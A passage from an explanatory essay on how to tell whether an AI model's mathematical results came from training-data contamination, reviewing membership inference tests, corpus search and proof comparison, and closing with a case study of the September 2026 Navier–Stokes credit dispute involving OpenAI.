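An evaluator can avoid this problem by first checking that the test is sensitive to exposure. The simplest check is to put the human solution in the prompt and see how much the success rate rises. If it barely rises, the evaluator should expect a flat result across the cutoff.

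### Differences between the two periods

*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (September 2026) asked GPT-4.1 to predict research ideas from a field's recent papers. At least one of its five ideas matched a later paper in 74.36% of the periods that its training data might have covered and in 72.76% of later periods. The difference is 1.6 percentage points (95% interval −5.3 to 8.5), so exposure could have raised the match rate by 8 points or had no effect.

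More data would narrow the interval but would not make the two periods comparable. They differed in how many papers the model could read beforehand, how many later papers its ideas could match, and perhaps how predictable the topics were. The study concludes that the interval cannot put a limit on the size of the contamination effect.

Sometimes performance differs between the two periods by more than exposure could plausibly explain. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) tested how well two methods could predict which of a paper's results would appear in its introduction. One method used a language model as a judge, and the other used a statistical profile built from measurements such as the length of a proof and the number of earlier results it depends on. Each method was scored by the probability that it ranked a result from the introduction above another result from the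 same paper, where 0.5 is chance.

To test for contamination, Gangloff scored both methods on 1,418 papers posted between November 2025 and August 2026, after the language models involved were released. Using the release date removes most of the uncertainty about the cutoff. The judge's score was 0.027 higher on these papers than on papers from 2010 to 2018, and the profile's was 0.064 higher. Gangloff concludes that neither method relied on memory of the papers, and attributes the difference to incomplete source files for the older papers.

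The improvement makes heavy reliance on memory unlikely. But the profile improved more than the judge, so the judge's lead fell from 0.148 to 0.112. With the profile as the control, the lead would shrink if the judge had memorized some of the older papers. It would also shrink if complete source files help the profile more than the judge, since the profile depends on measurements of the proofs. The comparison cannot separate these explanations unless both periods have equally complete files. The profile is also an imperfect control, because some of its measurements come from language models.

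Uncertain cutoffs tend to make the comparison underestimate the benefit of exposure, even when the earlier and later problems are equally hard. Some earlier papers never enter the training data, and drafts and post-training can bring in later solutions, as described above. If exposure to a solution raises the chance of success by *g* points, and a share *q* of the earlier solutions and a share *r* of the later ones reached the model, the expected gap in success rates is (*q* − *r*) × *g*. With *q* = 0.7 and *r* = 0.2, a true benefit of 20 points appears as a gap of 10.

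### Rerunning one problem on an older model

An evaluator who has only the April theorem cannot compare earlier problems with later ones, but can still give the theorem to an older model whose training ended before anyone discussed the proof, using the same prompt, the same number of attempts and no search tool. If the older model also proves it, a model of that strength can do so without having seen the proof in training. The October model may still have recalled the proof, but its success is no longer surprising.

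A failure by the older model is harder to interpret, because the model may have lacked either the proof in its training data or the ability to find it. The evaluator can measure the two models' difference in ability on other theorems. Suppose the October model proves the April theorem in 30% of attempts and the older model in 4%, a gap of 26 points. On 20 comparable theorems that neither model could have seen, they average 25% and 15%, a gap of 10 points, so the difference-in-differences is 16 points.

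Thousands of attempts would measure the two rates for the April theorem very precisely, but they would not show whether 16 points is unusual. Models have different strengths, so the gap between the same two models can vary widely from one theorem to the next. The evaluator should therefore look at the gap on each of the 20 comparison theorems. If five of them have gaps of 26 points or more, the April theorem does not stand out. If none does, the April theorem has the largest gap of the 21, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time and is the strongest evidence that 20 comparison theorems can provide.

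Testing older models can also show whether a result required a new one. In 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* objected that this did not demonstrate a new capability, because OpenAI had not shown that earlier models would fail. The mathematician Xiao Ma had already used a public model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, to reproduce the disproof. According to the essay, the only help Ma gave was to tell the model that a disproof was known, ask it for a few profound ideas, and ask it to develop one.

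That help may have mattered more than it appears. If the model had given the conjecture a 10% chance of being false, learning that it was false would provide 3.3 bits of information and could raise the model's chance of finding a disproof up to tenfold. Choosing which idea to develop may have provided more information. A proper control would give both models the same prompt, without these hints. It would also test older versions because, as The Intrinsic Perspective points out, nobody knows which earlier version would have failed.

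An older model of similar strength is rarely available. Newer models usually have later cutoffs and greater ability, and the results that attract the most attention are often those that no earlier model could match. Developers also withdraw old models, and successive releases may share pretraining and differ mainly in post-training data with no stated date.

Some weaker models are closely matched. In the physics half of the study by Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout, whose cutoffs are eight months apart, answered 15.5% and 16.8% of the questions from after their respective cutoffs, but models at that level would be unlikely to prove a new research theorem. The stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash answered 26.7% and 39.2%, so if only the newer one proved the April theorem, its greater ability could easily be the reason.

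A similarly strong model from another developer is sometimes easier to find, as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were for the 2024 Olympiad. But its training will also have differed in other ways, so a performance gap on one theorem is weaker evidence of exposure. The developer of the October model could make a better control by training a second copy only on text from before January, though this would be very expensive.

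## Looking for traces of one particular solution

Comparing groups of problems can show how much exposure helps a model on average, but not whether the October model was trained on the April proof. To find out, an investigator has to look for traces of that one paper. The developer can search the training text, while most outsiders can only prompt the model and read its proof.

### Searching the training text

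The simplest search is for exact wording. The investigator splits the April paper into n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens) and looks up each one in the corpus. Short runs such as "let G be a finite" occur in thousands of papers, while a run of 100 words won't match if even one symbol has been changed.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) needed documents that the open model OLMo 2 had not been trained on. They compared their candidates with about 9 trillion bytes of its published training data and discarded 156 that shared a passage of at least 40 words with that data. They acknowledge that shorter or heavily reworded overlaps may remain.

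A search can also start from the model's answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds the longest passages of an answer that occur verbatim in an OLMo model's 4.6 trillion training tokens. Its index sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, so the tool can look up a phrase as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. The tool keeps the longest and rarest passages, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and shows up to ten source documents for each. Tracing a typical answer takes about 4.5 seconds.

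In one of the team's examples, a model solved a combinatorics problem from a 2024 contest. The line of its solution calculating that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten appeared verbatim in the post-training data. Many textbooks contain similar lines, so this match is little evidence of where the solution came from. Liu and colleagues warn against assuming that a matching document caused the output. For the October model, a match on the definition of the unexpected auxiliary function would be far more informative than a match on a routine calculation.

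A change of notation can make exact matching miss the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on fragments of 7 tokens, but on fragments longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than another method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source. Each renamed variable breaks the match into short pieces that many documents share. A proof that uses φ where the April paper uses *f* would cause the same problem.

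Embedding search is less sensitive to wording. An embedding is a list of numbers calculated from a text so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The investigator embeds a description of the proof's key idea, retrieves the closest passages in the corpus, and has a mathematician or a language model read them. Spiesberger and colleagues used roughly this method to find reworded test questions in Olmo 3's training data. For a research theorem, the closest passages may only concern the same topic, and a two-line remark in a long set of lecture notes is easy to miss. Finding nothing is good evidence that the solution is absent only if the investigator searched for the idea in several notations as well as for the paper's wording.

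### Perplexity and Min-K% Prob

An investigator without the training corpus may still be able to measure the probability the model assigns to the April paper. Training on a text makes its tokens more probable, and most membership inference tests rely on this effect. These tests need either the model's weights or an API that returns the probability of each token in a supplied text.

The oldest measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty. Low perplexity can be a sign of exposure, but conventional writing also has it.

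Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed looking only at the least probable tokens. An unseen text usually contains a few tokens that the model did not expect, and training on the text should make them less surprising. Their score, Min-K% Prob, is

Min-K% Prob(x) = (1/E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where the sum covers the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and E is the number of those tokens. They set K to 20.

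Suppose the sentence that defines the auxiliary function has ten tokens. A model that was not trained on the paper gives eight of them a probability of 0.7 each, and gives the two decisive symbols 0.01 and 0.02. Min-20% Prob averages the natural logarithms of the two lowest values: (−4.61 − 3.91)/2 = −4.26. If training on the paper raises those two probabilities to 0.05 and 0.10, the score becomes (−3.00 − 2.30)/2 = −2.65, and the sentence's perplexity falls from 3.1 to 2.3.

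The investigator sees only one of these scores, and a plainer sentence that the model has never seen could equally score −2.65. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% Prob tends to mistake unseen text made up of common words for training data. One remedy is to score the paper with a reference model too, ideally one trained in the same way but without the paper, and subtract the reference model's score. This removes much of the effect of how hard the paper's text is to predict.

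### How often membership inference works

In early work, Shi and colleagues reported an average AUC of 0.72 for Min-K% Prob. AUC is the probability that a text from the training data scores higher than a text from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. But their training texts were Wikipedia articles written before 2017, and the other texts were about events from 2023 onwards. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *CheckMIABench* that other researchers gave these articles to a simple classifier that counted words and had no access to any language model. It identified 94.7% of the older articles with 5% false alarms, far better than the best membership test. An investigator who compares the April preprint with papers from November similarly risks mistaking unrelated differences between them for evidence of training.

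Tests perform much worse when the texts a model has seen in training are similar to those it hasn't. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found that the tests barely beat guessing in most settings on models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. They attribute this to very large training sets that the models pass through only a few times, and to an unclear boundary between seen and unseen text. Wang and colleagues obtained well-matched groups by testing models saved partway through a shuffled training set and comparing random samples of the texts from before and after that point. At a threshold that gave 1% false alarms, Min-K% Prob caught between 0.6% and 1.2% of the training texts, while flagging texts at random would catch 1%.

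Banaei and colleagues measured what a nearly ideal reference model would add. They repeated the last stage of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion weights, with one new document from each of 7,814 pairs inserted into the data. The two documents in each pair were matched by source, length and difficulty, and a coin flip determined which one was inserted. The reference was the original model, which the Allen Institute for AI had trained on the same data in the same order, without the insertions. The table shows their results alongside those of Wang and colleagues.

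| Test | Exposure | Training texts caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Min-K% Prob, models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights | Ordinary training text | 0.6–1.2% |
| Best result without a reference model, OLMo 2 1B | One copy | 1.6% |
| Ideal reference model, all types of document | One copy | 3.8% |
| Same, adjusted for the noise in each document's score | One copy | 8.8% |
| Ideal reference model, arXiv papers only | One copy | 6% |
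| | Two copies | 14% |
| | Four copies | 41% |
| | Eight copies | 79% |

The rates for repeated papers are rough because each comes from only about 100 pairs, but several copies of a proof are clearly much easier to detect than one. The test also did much better on short, formulaic posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange, catching 52% of them when they had their own threshold. Scoring more text helped, but for long arXiv papers, going beyond the first 4,096 tokens added almost nothing.

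Even with a single copy, the inserted document gained more probability than its partner in 85% of pairs. The rate for single copies was low because the gains varied so much between documents that few stood out. ArXiv papers that the team had not inserted also became more probable, because the model had trained on other arXiv papers. Their average log-probability per token rose by 0.042, and inserting a paper added only a further 0.023. The October model could therefore assign the April paper a higher probability than an older model does just because it trained on more recent mathematics.

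The format of the tested text also matters. In an exploratory comparison, the team trained the model on papers' LaTeX source, the code in which mathematicians write papers, and then scored text extracted from the PDFs. The effect was only about a third as large. An investigator who tests only the PDF could fail to detect that a model was trained on the source.

A more elaborate test is not enough to fix the problem. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to run one of the strongest known tests. Its AUC stayed below 0.7 under ordinary training conditions and was 0.55 for the largest model, which had about a billion weights. Changing the random order of the training data could also reverse many of the test's results for individual texts.

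Results were similar on a somewhat larger model, the 8-billion-weight Hubble. Wei and colleagues, who proposed spiking training data, found that tests without a reference had AUCs of 0.52 to 0.56 after the model trained on one copy and at least 0.98 after it trained on 64 or more. None of these controlled studies tested a model with more than 12 billion weights, so detection rates for frontier models are unknown.

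Exposure in post-training may be easier to detect. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that studies have consistently found fine-tuned models much more vulnerable to membership inference than pretrained ones. If the developer turned the April theorem into a practice problem, a test might detect that problem even if it missed the preprint. Traces from earlier training can also survive post-training. In the OLMo 2 experiment, 89% of the average effect of the inserted documents remained afterward.

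### What a positive or negative result is worth

Suppose a test flags 5% of texts that were in the training data and falsely flags 1% of those that weren't, which is close to the best rates for a paper seen once. Suppose also that, judging by the dates, there is a 30% chance that the April proof was in the training data. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 such cases.

| | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
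|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 15 | 285 | 300 |
| Not exposed | 7 | 693 | 700 |
| Total | 22 | 978 | 1,000 |

Of the 22 positives, 15 are correct, so a positive result raises the probability of exposure from 30% to about 68%. Of the 978 negatives, 285 are wrong, so a negative result lowers it only from 30% to about 29%. Almost 98% of results are negative, so the test will usually change the investigator's estimate very little.

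In the worked example at the start, someone who initially saw a 20% chance that the model was capable of solving the problem would raise that to 53% after it succeeded, given a 30% chance of exposure. A negative membership test leaves the estimate at 53%, while a positive one lowers it to 33%. A developer's announcement that a membership test found no contamination is therefore very weak evidence against contamination, unless the test can detect most single exposures.

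The probability of exposure after a positive result depends heavily on the probability before it. If the paper appeared so late that the chance of exposure was only 5%, the same positive would raise it to just 21%. An investigator who tries several scores, or several values of K, and reports only the positive one also has a false-alarm rate above 1%. With five tests at 1% each, the rate can be as high as 5%.

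### Tests for whole collections

Evidence that is too weak to identify one document can still identify a group of documents. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the insertions at the 5% significance level when they used the ideal reference model. They needed 14 when the reference was trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 when it was the publicly released checkpoint from before the final stage.

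An investigator could use this approach to test whether the October model trained on April's preprints in the theorem's field. A positive result would make it more likely that the April paper was in the training data, although the crawler could still have missed it. Comparable papers that the model did not see are hard to find, because most unseen papers will be newer. When Banaei and colleagues compared StackExchange posts with groups of 13 arXiv papers that they had never inserted into the training data, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

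*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses the order of a benchmark's questions, so it doesn't need unseen texts. If the order is arbitrary, we wouldn't expect a model that has never seen the benchmark to assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one, but a model that trained on the file may do so because it has learned the order.

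In the simplest version, the investigator calculates the probability of the benchmark's questions in their published order and in *m* shuffled orders. If *b* of the shuffled orders are more probable than the published one, the p-value is (*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1). For example, if none of 99 shuffled orders is more probable, the p-value is 0.01. This method guarantees control of the false-alarm rate, which most membership tests don't. A faster version splits the benchmark into blocks and combines their results. On a model with 1.4 billion weights, it reliably detected sets of 1,000 or fewer questions that appeared at least ten times in the training data, and sometimes sets that appeared only twice.

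The order test cannot be applied to the April theorem, because a single theorem has no order to shuffle. The steps of its proof have an order, but it is not arbitrary, so even a model that had never seen the proof would assign a higher probability to an order that puts each lemma before its use. The test also requires token probabilities, which many users of commercial models cannot obtain.

### Questioning the model

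Anyone with access to a chatbot can give it the beginning of the April paper and ask it to continue. A long continuation that closely matches the paper would be strong evidence of exposure, especially if it included arbitrary details such as the names of constants or the order of examples. The investigator should also give the same opening to an older model to see how much of the continuation is predictable.

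A model's failure to continue the paper is very weak evidence that it never saw the paper. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their test rated most likely to be in the training data of a model with 140 million weights, and 713 of them were. For each text, they calculated the chance that the model, given the first 50 tokens, would reproduce the next 50. Even for the easiest of the 713, an investigator would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of one success, so a completion test would have missed them all.

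Another approach is to ask a model what a paper contains. *IdeaScientist*, the October 2026 study of AI-generated research ideas, used this method to check whether its models remembered recent papers. The team gave five models only the titles of ten papers published in 2026 and asked each model to describe the contents. None of the models recognized any of the papers.

These 50 queries are weaker evidence than they seem. One of the models, GPT-OSS-120B, came out in August 2025, so it could not have trained on any of the papers and was certain to fail all ten of its queries. For the other models, ten papers are too few to rule out even fairly common recall. A model that could describe a quarter of such papers would still fail on all ten about 6% of the time. The check also lacked a positive control, such as asking about ten equally obscure papers from 2024 that the models had probably trained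 on. If the models had failed on those too, their failures on the 2026 papers would be almost no evidence that they hadn't trained on them.

*IdeaScientist* acknowledges that the check cannot detect whether a model remembers a paper's method or a paraphrase of its content. For the April theorem, this limitation matters more than the small sample, because a model could remember the auxiliary function without connecting it to the title of the paper that introduced it. Better questions would describe the problem and ask which functions people have used on it, or who has worked on it. Such a question led GPT-5 Pro to name Noga Alon's paper. The investigator should check any answer, because a model may guess a paper's contents from the question or invent a paper.

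### Searching the developer's records

A developer can search its own records for the April paper instead of inferring exposure from the model's behaviour. Finding the paper in the raw web crawl shows only that the developer collected it, since filters may have removed it before training. The final training batches show whether the model trained on the paper, how many times, and when.

Such records can be very precise. In OLMo 2's final stage of pretraining, each of the 23,852 updates to the weights used 512 chunks of 4,096 tokens. A seed, the starting value of a random number generator, fixed the order of the chunks. Banaei and colleagues rebuilt that order from the seed, so they knew which text the model had processed at every update. They also had to verify it, because filtering or displacement affected a few of their insertions, which means that a list of documents intended for training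 can differ slightly from what the model processed.

The developer could also look for the paper's effect in copies of the model saved during training. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the average probability of an inserted document stayed flat until the model trained on it, then jumped and gradually declined. By the end of the stage, documents inserted early had kept at most about 21% of their peak gain. A jump in the April paper's score just after the update containing it would be better evidence that the paper had affected the model than the paper's final score, although a single document's score is noisy.

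A thorough search would cover post-training examples, user sessions used for training, and any pages the model opened during the test, and would look for the idea as well as the wording. Suppose such a search finds 90% of exposures and never gives a false alarm. Finding nothing would lower the probability of exposure from 30% to 4%, whereas a negative result on the membership test would lower it only to 29%.

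Outsiders cannot verify such a search unless the developer gives an auditor access. The same problem affects OpenAI's check of its data in the Navier–Stokes dispute. At a minimum, the developer can publish what it searched, the search terms, and how many deliberately planted paraphrases the search found.

### Comparing the two proofs

Sometimes the only evidence is the human proof and the model's proof. The comparison should focus on features that a copied proof would probably share with the original and an independent one would not. Shared standard notation is almost no evidence of copying, since almost every mathematician calls a small positive number ε. A shared unusual lemma, unnecessary assumption or odd constant is stronger evidence.

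Suppose the April paper uses the constant 1/17 at a step where any positive number below 1/10 would work. Suppose also that a model that had learned the proof would reuse 1/17 half the time, while a model working independently would choose it once in 200 attempts. If the model's proof also uses 1/17, that result is 100 times as likely with exposure as without it, which would raise the probability of exposure from 30% to 98%. These rates are invented, and estimating real ones requires independent proofs of the same theorem, for example from a model released before April.

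Shared errors can be even stronger evidence, because nothing in the mathematics leads to them. Two correct proofs may still share a harmless slip, such as a wrong page number in a citation or a misprint in a side remark. But a long proof contains hundreds of small choices, so some unlikely-looking matches will occur by chance. The investigator should therefore list the April paper's distinctive features before reading the model's proof.

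Similarity may also come from a common source. If the April paper and the model both adapted the 2019 paper, they could share its notation, its lemmas and even its mistakes, even if the model never saw the April paper. Features that appear in the April paper but not in the 2019 one are therefore the useful evidence. The matching counterexamples to Erdős Problem 397 show the risk of mistaking a common source for contamination.

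A model's proof may also resemble the human one because there is only one natural way to prove the theorem. *IdeaScientist* includes a procedure that an investigator could adapt to test this. A language model receives a research problem and the three closest earlier papers, and proposes up to three solutions without seeing the idea under review. A separate call to the model then checks whether any of those solutions contains the idea. The idea scores 0 if it is a trivial combination of earlier work, 1/3 if it is a routine extension, 2/3 if it needs a non-obvious step, and 1 if it is surprising. The system's own ideas averaged 0.36 at best, close to the score for a routine extension.

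For the April theorem, the investigator could give the earlier literature to several mathematicians who do not know the proof, or to models from before January, and ask how they would try to prove the theorem. If half of them propose the auxiliary function, finding it in the October model's proof is weak evidence of exposure. If none of them does, it is stronger evidence, though the October model may just be better at finding such functions.

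Differences between the proofs are harder to interpret. A model could take only the auxiliary function from the April paper, rename it, and prove everything else in its own way. The two proofs would then look different but share the decisive idea. A difference is more informative if a model that knew the human proof would have had no reason to produce it. GPT-5 Pro's weaker bound in the convex optimization test is an example.

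If the October model's proof uses neither the auxiliary function nor anything equivalent, the model probably did not copy the April argument. It may still have learned from the paper that the theorem is true.

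## The Navier–Stokes dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that settles the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. About 12 hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had published closely related results. Throughout their project, they had entered their drafts into Codex, an OpenAI product. OpenAI's proof passed a check in Lean, so it is correct. The dispute is over whether the pair's unpublished work, or news of it, helped OpenAI's system find the proof.

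Unlike the April theorem, this result had no earlier human proof. Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved a simpler related problem, so OpenAI's system could have adapted ideas from their drafts but could not have recalled the whole answer from them.

### Blowup, with and without a force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p = νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0,

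where *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure and *f* is any outside force, such as gravity. The number ν measures viscosity, the internal friction that makes honey flow more slowly than water. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. A solution "blows up" if it starts out smooth but its speed grows without limit within a finite time.

In an unforced blowup, the force *f* is zero and the fluid breaks down by its own motion. In a forced one, the mathematician may design *f*. Almost any flow that blows up can be made to satisfy the equations by defining *f* as whatever is left over when the flow is put into them, but that force usually becomes infinite too. The hard part is finding a flow whose infinite terms cancel, so that the force stays smooth even at the moment of blowup.

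Charles Fefferman's official statement gives four versions of the problem. In versions A and B, an unforced flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. In versions C and D, which allow a smooth force, some flow breaks down. OpenAI proved C and D. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that many experts find the forced version unnatural, and that three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without the force. Lei and Ren (2026) report in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* that Alpöge and Buckmaster have since announced an unforced blowup.

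### The programme of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa

Both sides built on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had been developing in Spain for several years. Most specialists were using computers to look for blowups that occur without an external force. Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 dissertation, which Córdoba supervised, introduced methods that needed no computer, and the two concentrated on constructing forces that would cause a blowup.

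Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* outlines the technique. The pair construct an infinite sequence of layers, each a solution without a singularity, and combine them in what Martínez-Zoroa calls an "infinite cascade" to produce a solution that blows up. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the sum of infinitely many smooth forces can be rough.

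By 2023 they had constructed a blowup for the Euler equations with a rough force. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) gives the force's exact smoothness, which guarantees first derivatives but not second ones. With Fan Zheng, they extended the construction to a version of Navier–Stokes with much weaker viscosity. They also obtained a blowup with a spatially smooth force for the porous media equation, which describes fluid seeping through a material such as sand.

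The earlier work still lacked forcing that was smooth in both space and time. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu (2026) achieved this for porous media in *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing*, by adapting Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's techniques. Alpöge and Buckmaster then achieved smooth forcing for the Euler equations and for the Boussinesq equations, which describe fluids driven by buoyancy. In a statement released with the results, Buckmaster wrote that neither he nor Alpöge nor a language model had proposed the programme, and that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa deserved credit for its basic idea. Fefferman called those two the heroes of the story.

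Much of the human work that could have helped OpenAI's system was therefore already public. The dispute is over what Alpöge and Buckmaster had added to it by the end of August.

### From the Euler proof to OpenAI's announcement

The dates below come from Buckmaster's statement, OpenAI's announcement and press reports.

| Date in 2026 | Alpöge and Buckmaster | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Before mid-August | Obtain the porous media result after months of slow progress | |
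| 15 August | Obtain forced blowup for Boussinesq and Euler | |
| 22 August | Verify the Euler proof in Lean | |
| 28 August | | Begins training a new internal model |
| 1 September | | Hears a rumour and launches its effort |
| 3 September | Buckmaster emails an OpenAI mathematician about the rumour | The mathematician asks for details "to avoid competing" |
| 5 September | | Agents finish the Navier–Stokes proof |
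| 6 September | Buckmaster has two calls with OpenAI | Finishes the Lean verification |
| 7 September | Publish three results just before midnight | |
| 8 September | | Publishes its proof |
| 11 September | | Australian broadcaster ABC reports a new denial about Codex prompts |

Buckmaster and Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude as well as Codex, mostly with GPT-5.6 Sol. They used the newer GPT-6 Astra only to write up and audit their arguments. They also believed they had a blowup for Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity, but had not finished checking it in Lean when they published the other results. Of all their work, this was the closest to what OpenAI proved.

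### What the agents received

OpenAI ran its new model as a system of communicating agents, divided into groups. The agents could run code and read a cached copy of the internet. OpenAI gave them the Millennium problems and some easier problems.

Nearly 100 agents worked on one of these, the Euler problem, for about 50 hours and found an unforced blowup. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler solution in their prompts. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished 88 hours after the first agents had started, so it had the Euler solution for at most about 38 hours.

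People continued to steer the work during that time. They encouraged groups to try different approaches, used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and passed those ideas to the others. They also replaced the model partway through with a version that had more training. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the effort's computing cost at several million dollars.

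Buckmaster writes that on 6 September OpenAI showed him a prompt and initially told him that the model had been given only the problem statement, and that Bubeck told Alpöge there had been "very little human input". OpenAI corrected this account during the call as colleagues sent Bubeck details. An entire team had worked on the problem, tried several approaches, and used Codex to write the prompt that Buckmaster saw. OpenAI's published account broadly agrees with the corrected version.

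This steering makes it harder to say what the system could do unaided, but it did not necessarily expose the system to the pair's work. Passing an agent's idea from one group to another introduces no outside material, although choosing which ideas to pass on does add human judgement. OpenAI has not described how its staff made those choices.

### The Codex sessions

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) distinguishes two of Buckmaster's concerns. One is that OpenAI pursued a direction it had learned about from the pair's work, and the other is that private material from Codex contributed. On 6 September, he asked OpenAI whether the model had access to the pair's sessions or had trained on them. By his account, OpenAI answered that the model did not look up user data, but did not reply when he asked again about training. He said in his statement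 that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the data and that he had not seen the proof.

In its announcement two days later, OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before publication, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. On training, it said only, as noted earlier, that the pair's de-identified data was unlikely to have helped but that it could not rule this out.

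By 11 September, an OpenAI spokesperson had told ABC that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts of the previous two months to have "influenced the system in any way, including training". Smithsonian Magazine also carried the statement. theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the mathematics forum Mathstodon, asked why the statement covered only two months, and how OpenAI could now rule out something it had been unable to rule out three days earlier.

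OpenAI may have established when it stopped collecting user data for this model. If collection ended in early July, later prompts could not have entered training, whatever they contained, which would explain both the certainty and the two-month limit. OpenAI has not given this as the reason, and no outsider is known to have checked the statement.

If the statement is true, it rules out the most worrying material, because the two months before 11 September include the Euler breakthrough of 15 August and every draft that followed. Even without the statement, the timing was tight, because OpenAI would have had to collect the August drafts, remove the identifying details and train on the text within three weeks, while the pair were still trying to make the proof readable.

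The statement does not cover sessions from before 11 July, which had much more time to reach a training set. In the months before that date, Alpöge and Buckmaster were working through the literature and strengthening earlier results. Some of that work may have concerned how to make a force smooth in time as well as in space, as versions C and D require. The statement also mentions only Buckmaster's prompts, and Alpöge may have had sessions of his own.

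Buckmaster says he paid OpenAI a large bill from his research funds, but that does not show which of the company's data terms applied to his sessions.

The new model's training dates don't rule out contamination either. OpenAI says it had been training the model since 28 August, yet by 1 September the model had already shown a "step change" in performance. Four days is very short for pretraining a frontier model from scratch, so OpenAI was probably continuing to train an existing model, whose older training data could have included earlier sessions.

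The early sessions remain a possible source, but probably a minor one, because they dealt with simpler equations and built on public papers. With the pair's permission, OpenAI could test this better than anyone by searching its training data for their drafts.

### Search and prompts

The pair published their Euler paper two days after the agents had finished, so the agents could not have found it in the cached internet, however recent the copy was, unless someone had leaked a draft online. But several of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers had been online for years. The agents could have read them, and the model had probably trained on them as well.

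OpenAI could publish a list of the pages the agents opened and search the agents' 2.7 million messages for the names of the four mathematicians. Both steps would show when an idea first appeared and what the agents had been reading shortly before, without anyone having to read the whole record.

Bubeck told reporters, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models." Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that he emphatically denied any influence from the pair's work. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts during the September talks, which is a point in its favour. But its announcement describes the prompts without reproducing them, so readers have to rely on OpenAI's account of what they contained.

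Buckmaster's email of 3 September is unlikely to have supplied any mathematical ideas. In the email, which he quotes in full, he writes that he and Alpöge have work they are confident in and will post shortly. He does not mention fluids or forces.

### The rumour

The rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort was wrong. Alpöge and Buckmaster had not solved Navier–Stokes or any other Millennium problem. Buckmaster heard that Anthropic had resolved a major open problem, although his work with Alpöge was a private collaboration. According to eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week*, a prediction that Claude had solved Navier–Stokes drew 3.4 million views in one weekend, and every specific detail in it was wrong.

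A false rumour can still direct effort towards a problem that turns out to be solvable. Suppose OpenAI learned from the rumour which of the six open Millennium problems to attack, that the answer was a blowup, and that the construction used a force. If the alternatives were equally likely, a random guess would get all three right one time in 6 × 2 × 2 = 24. By the earlier reasoning about bits of help, the information could then have multiplied the chance of success by at most 24. If only one person in 20 would have thought of using a force, the limit rises to 6 × 2 × 20 = 240.

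That helps a lot in choosing where to spend several million dollars, but it is very little compared with what writing the proof requires. If OpenAI's first prompts covered every version of the problem, as the company says, the rumour could have influenced the agents' work mainly through later decisions about where to assign more agents.

OpenAI says it concentrated on Navier–Stokes because of the Euler result, which is a good mathematical reason. The dates and durations it gives imply that the Euler agents finished on 3 September at the earliest, the day Buckmaster wrote to say that he was probably the person in the rumour. Anyone who knew his field could have guessed that the rumour concerned fluids. Buckmaster also writes that Alpöge had received tips that someone had passed information about their progress to OpenAI, though he does not say what the information was. The time when OpenAI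 moved the agents and its staff's messages about the move would show how much these hints mattered.

Buckmaster was suspicious mainly because of the forced approach. He considered the word "forced" to be "a bright red flag" because he knew of almost nobody else working that way. He doubted that a model would arrive at that approach from the problem statement within days. Martínez-Zoroa agrees that most other groups were considering the unforced problem.

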